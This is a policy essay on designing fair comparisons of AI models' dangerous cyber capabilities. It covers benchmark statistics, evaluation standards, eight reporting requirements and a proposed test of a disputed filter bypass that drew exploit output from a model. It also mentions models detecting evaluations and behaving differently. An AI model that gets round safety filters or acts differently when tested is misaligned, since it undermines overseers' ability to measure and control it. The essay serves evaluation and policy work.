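If two models each solve half the tasks, with no tendency to solve the same ones, one will succeed where the other fails on 50% of tasks. If this happens on only 20% of tasks, the margin of error for the difference between their scores with 41 tasks falls from 22 points to 14. The number of tasks needed to show that one model is at most 10 points worse falls from 310 to about 125. Calculating these smaller numbers requires task-by-task results.

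Similar tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose a test has 310 tasks, but they consist of 31 groups of ten variations on the same flaw. A model that understands a flaw will probably solve most of its variations. If m is the number of tasks in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the test is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. With a correlation of 0.5, the 310 tasks are worth only 56, and the margin of error for two separately tested models grows from about 8 points to 18. ExploitBench's flaws are all in one JavaScript engine, so its 41 tasks may also be worth fewer than 41.

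Running each task ten times gives a better estimate of how reliably a model exploits those 41 flaws, but little information about how it would do on others.

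## A standard for fair comparisons of dangerous capabilities

A test with enough tasks and a strict margin can still mislead if it compares the wrong models. Existing guidance covers most other parts of an AI test but gives little help with choosing the comparator.

### Outdated models in published research

Test results in academic papers easily fall behind the technology. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used an AI model to sort 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026, and found 18,574 that tested language models on applied work such as medicine, law and coding. They used Epoch AI's general capability index to compare the strongest model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

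The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. In 174 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the strongest model was listed as GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, and in several hundred more it was identified only as "ChatGPT".

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full texts included a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead cuts the median gap to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the gap was 3.52 points, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out about three months apart. The 3.52-point figure is better supported, although authors who report test dates may also be more likely to use new models.

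Many papers also left out important settings. Only 21.2% of the 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of about the models tested.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, so they can't say which conclusions would change with a newer model. They also didn't study tests of dangerous capabilities, which government institutes often run within weeks of a model's release. But an official who searches the literature for what "AI" can do may well find results for a model that attackers have already replaced with a newer one.

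### What existing standards cover

NIST acknowledges that many AI evaluations don't state precisely what they measured. Draft guidance from its centre CAISI, AI 800-2, covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's advice to qualify claims and release transcripts, but argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. One model can fail on the same tasks every time while another with the same accuracy fails on different tasks each time, and an attacker who can retry gains much more from the second.

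In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the draft with more detailed advice on elicitation. It recommends agreeing on the plan before collecting data and keeping full logs. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final score. On ExploitBench, that would leave only 8 to 12 of the 41 flaws for the final score, so testers of dangerous capabilities will often have to tune on a separate set of tasks. The guidance doesn't cover tests of AI agents or safeguards, although most of the disputed hacking tests used agents.

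AISI's elicitation protocol is a checklist for experiments that try to improve a model's performance. It calls for a baseline, a pilot study and a record of both failed and successful techniques. AISI admits that current methods often transfer poorly from one model to another, which is a problem for any head-to-head test.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for what developers should report about chemical and biological benchmarks. These include the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs and whether the developer decided in advance what result would disprove its conclusion. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a developer can meet all of them with a badly designed test. A developer that doesn't compare its model with human experts must offer and explain another comparison, but no criterion covers how to choose a rival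 model.

Medical researchers have separate checklists for a trial's plan and its finished report. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items for the plan. Researchers must explain their choice of comparator, say whether they want to show superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority, and disclose any authority the sponsor has over the trial. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items for the report, including any changes after the trial began and how researchers actually gave both treatments.

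That last item would be useful in AI testing, because settings often change between the plan and the run. Starace, for example, planned to compare harnesses with the models' reasoning modes on, but turned reasoning off to control costs and disclosed the change.

Some evidence suggests that such checklists improve reporting. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials that found more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items in journals that endorsed CONSORT. Those journals may have had stricter editors, so the checklist may not have caused the difference. Like registration, complete reporting doesn't make an unfair comparison fair.

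### Eight requirements

These requirements apply to any comparison used to argue for a policy on dangerous capabilities. Those marked "new" are original proposals, and the others adapt existing guidance.

1. State the policy question, the exact version of each model, the date of the test and which safeguards were on. An official considering an export control needs to know what a model adds to what people abroad can already get. A defence agency may want to know how soon open-weight models will catch up, which calls for different comparators.

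2. Choose the comparators by a written rule before seeing any results, and list the models that the rule excludes (new). Explaining the choice, as SPIRIT requires, still lets a sponsor pick a convenient rival and then justify it. For an export control, the rule could select the best closed model and the best open-weight model that anyone could use on the day before the disputed release, according to an index that none of the parties runs.

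3. Give every model the same starting point, hints and human help, and include safe controls such as repaired code (new). Semgrep's models did far better on an isolated function than on a whole file, and AISLE's first test missed false alarms because it used only vulnerable code.

4. Run every model in a common harness and again in the best harness available for it (new). The common harness compares the models under the same conditions, and the second run comes closer to what a determined user could achieve. Each developer should be able to recommend settings for its own model, as Heres and colleagues suggested for drug doses, and every model should get the same number of hours of tuning. Testers should follow the distinction drawn by METR (2024) between faults in the test and real failures by the model. They can repair a broken tool at any time, but they should not correct the model's own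 mistakes once the scored run has begun. If the two harnesses rank the models differently, the report should say so prominently.

5. Report results at several budgets, measured in tokens, money and attempts. With only one budget, a sponsor can choose the point at which two models look closest. One set of long runs can supply most of the figures, because the logs show how many tokens each success took. A model that knows it has a smaller budget might work differently, so testers should check a few of the shorter budgets directly.

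6. Score refusals both ways, once with the safeguards that users face and once with the safeguards off, and publish the number of refusals. A claim about what two models can do should never compare one model's score with safeguards to the other's score without them.

7. Fix the margin before the test, and show that the tasks can separate a strong model from a weak one (new). Officials should choose the margin, because it determines how much extra danger they are willing to treat as negligible. If the confidence interval includes the margin, the report should call the result undecided. Testers also have to account for related tasks and repeated runs. NIST offers statistical models in AI 800-3 that often measure the uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

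8. Disclose who ran the test, who paid for it and who could block publication, and release the logs and task-by-task results where this is safe. Testers should also enter each planned comparison in a public register (new), so that others can notice if the results never appear.

If a comparison meets only some of these requirements, several small disadvantages can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if each of nine settings preserves 95% of a model's performance, all nine together preserve only 63%. This assumes that the effects are independent, but in practice one good setting can sometimes make up for a bad one.

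### How far the medical analogy goes

Too small an inference budget can weaken one side of an AI comparison, much as too low a dose can weaken a drug in a trial. Drug researchers look for the best dose because too much can harm the patient. Extra tokens mostly just cost money, so AI testers can instead show how performance changes as the budget grows.

A vendor that tests its own model has much the same opportunities to bias the comparison as a drug company that sponsors a trial. The vendor may have even more control, because it can update its model during the test or refuse outsiders access to the version without safeguards.

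AI models are easier to compare than drugs in one respect, because two models can attempt identical tasks as often as testers like, whereas a patient cured by one drug can't become ill again in exactly the same way to try the other. Testers therefore don't need to divide tasks randomly between the models, and can usually use fewer tasks. But a model may have seen the answers in training or detect that it is being tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models may behave differently when they detect signs of an evaluation, and that a model can detect these signs without its output showing it.

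AI results also go out of date much faster than drug trial results. Risperidone is the same molecule it was in the 1990s, so old trials of it are still useful. Fable 5's score on Mercor's test fell within a month because Anthropic changed a filter. So a comparison should expire when a developer changes either model or its safeguards, or when a stronger comparator becomes available.

The most serious difference is that nobody knows the best way to elicit a model's abilities. Drug researchers can run studies to find a good dose, but someone may discover a much better harness a week after an AI test ends. A success proves that a model can do a task, so a high score is stronger grounds for a policy than a low one, which shows only that these testers couldn't get the model to do more. This is especially true of an open-weight model that thousands of people will go on improving.

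Averages also matter less in security than in medicine. A doctor wants to know how a typical patient will do, but one successful attack can cause enormous harm. McCaslin and colleagues therefore suggest that a model's best result may deserve extra weight.

### Cost, secrecy and access

Small organisations may object that they can't afford to test every model in two harnesses at several budgets. Starace, an independent researcher, completed 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs with five models and three harnesses, so a large comparison doesn't require a large institution. But half of the 30 combinations of model, harness and difficulty were incomplete, mostly because of a software fault, and the runs used office tasks, which are usually cheaper to run than hacking tasks.

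A long hacking run costs AISI about $10 on average, so 10,000 runs would cost about $100,000, plus the experts' time to build and check the tasks. That is a lot for a university group but little for a government deciding whether to shut down a major product. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question what testers with limited resources should prioritize. For comparisons, they should drop the second harness before they drop the comparator rule or the disclosures, which cost almost nothing.

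The need for secrecy is a stronger objection, because publishing a test could teach attackers new methods or let developers train on the answers. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, which confirms them in a public statement. This is realistic, since *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) reports that several developers already share many details with national AI safety institutes.

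Such a statement needs figures, which CAISI's reported praise for Anthropic's safeguards lacked. Publishing the number of runs, the comparator rule and the size of the gap would rarely help an attacker. In June, Anthropic could have reported how often each of its eight models succeeded, and whether they had hints, without revealing the flaw.

Outsiders often can't get a model without safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends giving government institutes access under strict security, and asks developers at least to disclose whether a model has crossed a danger threshold they set in advance. Testers without access can still report the range of scores the model could have reached without refusals. For Fable 5, they can do this using its two published scores on GPQA Diamond.

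### A reduced test for urgent decisions

In June the government acted within a day of Amazon's call, which left no time for a full comparison. Testers can work quickly if they prepare. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release, and NIST (2026) lists "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese frontier models among CAISI's activities.

A reduced test (also new) could take about three days if an institute kept the tasks, harness and comparator rule ready:

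- Before the first run, the testers write down the question, the model versions and the comparators on one page.
- They run the disputed model, its strongest public rival and one weak model on 30 prepared tasks and the repaired version of each.
- Every model gets the same harness, one generous budget and three attempts per task.
- The testers report all refusals and failures, and set a date for the full test.

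If two models disagree on 30% of the tasks, a 30-task test has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on the difference between their scores. That is precise enough to detect a gap like the one between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on Firefox exploits, but far too imprecise to show that two models are equal. Officials could conclude that there is a large gap, that they don't know yet, or that a rival produced a particular output in, say, two of three attempts. Any restriction that relies on the reduced test should end on a fixed date unless the full test supports it.

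### A test for the June dispute

Anthropic based its argument on one exploit demonstration, but officials were worried about the whole underlying model. A useful test would have measured what someone could get from Fable 5 through Amazon's bypass that they couldn't already get from a public model. It would have needed five arms (groups that get different treatments).

| Arm | Conditions | Purpose |
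|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June filters on, using the request to fix the code | Measures what the bypass gave users |
| Mythos 5 | Cyber filters off, with a direct request for flaws and exploits | Estimates the most that any bypass could give |
| Best closed public model, probably Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 | Normal safeguards on, using the request that worked best in tuning | Measures what users could already get |
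| Best open-weight model, possibly Kimi K2.7 | Testers' own copy, using the request that worked best in tuning | Measures what a US order could hardly take away |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Normal safeguards on, using the request that worked best in tuning | Checks that the tasks are hard enough to expose a weak model |

The tasks would be 230 flaws that developers had repaired too recently for the fixes to be in any model's training data. Each model would get the whole project as it was before the repair, with no hint about where to look. The testers would switch off internet access, because models could otherwise look up the fixes. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI considers internet access a particularly consequential choice for the same reason. The testers would exclude flaws that Anthropic's models found, because those flaws would favour Mythos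 5. The flaws should come from as many separate projects as possible.

The testers would write down the manual steps that Amazon's researchers used to turn Fable 5's output into scripts, and follow the same steps for every model. A script would count as a success if it triggered the flaw in the old code but not in the repaired code, so nobody would have to judge whether two demonstrations were "the same". Each model would get three attempts per task, and one success would be enough, because an attacker can search a copy of the source code repeatedly without alerting anyone. The testers would also run every model on the repaired projects to count false alarms.

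Officials could base the margin on Anthropic's own results. In its unguided bug-hunting test, Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 by 18.5 percentage points. Halving that lead, following the FDA's approach to reteplase, gives a margin of about 9 points. A public model would then pass only if the test ruled out a shortfall of 9 points or more against Fable 5 with the bypass. The FDA started from a cautious estimate of the older drug's benefit, so officials with Anthropic's full data might choose a smaller margin.

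If Fable 5 and the public model disagreed on 30% of the tasks, 230 tasks would give an equally good public model an 80% chance of passing. The testers would pick the strongest public model during tuning, on separate tasks. If they picked it after the scored test, luck could help one of the candidates pass. The 90% confidence interval would extend about 6 points either way, which gives three possible outcomes:

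- Fable 5 leads by 2 points, and the interval runs from −4 to 8. The public model passes, which supports Anthropic's argument about the bypass.
- Fable 5 leads by 20 points, and the interval runs from 14 to 26. The bypass gave users substantially more than they could already get, which supports the officials' concern.
- Fable 5 leads by 8 points, and the interval runs from 2 to 14. The result is undecided, and the testers need more tasks.

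A tie would mean little unless Mythos 5 clearly beat the public models and Haiku 4.5 did clearly worse. The testers would also need Anthropic's logs to see when Opus 4.8 had answered in place of Fable 5. Those answers count when measuring what the product gives users, but not when measuring what Fable 5 itself can do.

Testing five models in the common harness, with three attempts at each of 460 projects (230 vulnerable and 230 repaired), would take 6,900 runs. Repeating the vulnerable projects in each model's best harness would add 3,450. Based on AISI's costs and Anthropic's OpenBSD search, each run would probably cost $10 to $20, or roughly $100,000 to $200,000 in all. AISI would be a better choice to lead the test than CAISI, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic and the department could both comment on the plan, but neither should be able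 to block the results.

An institute with the tasks ready could probably have finished testing during the 18 days the controls were in force. Even if a public model had passed, officials could have argued that the next bypass might expose more of Mythos 5's abilities. They could have estimated how much more from the difference between the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arms.
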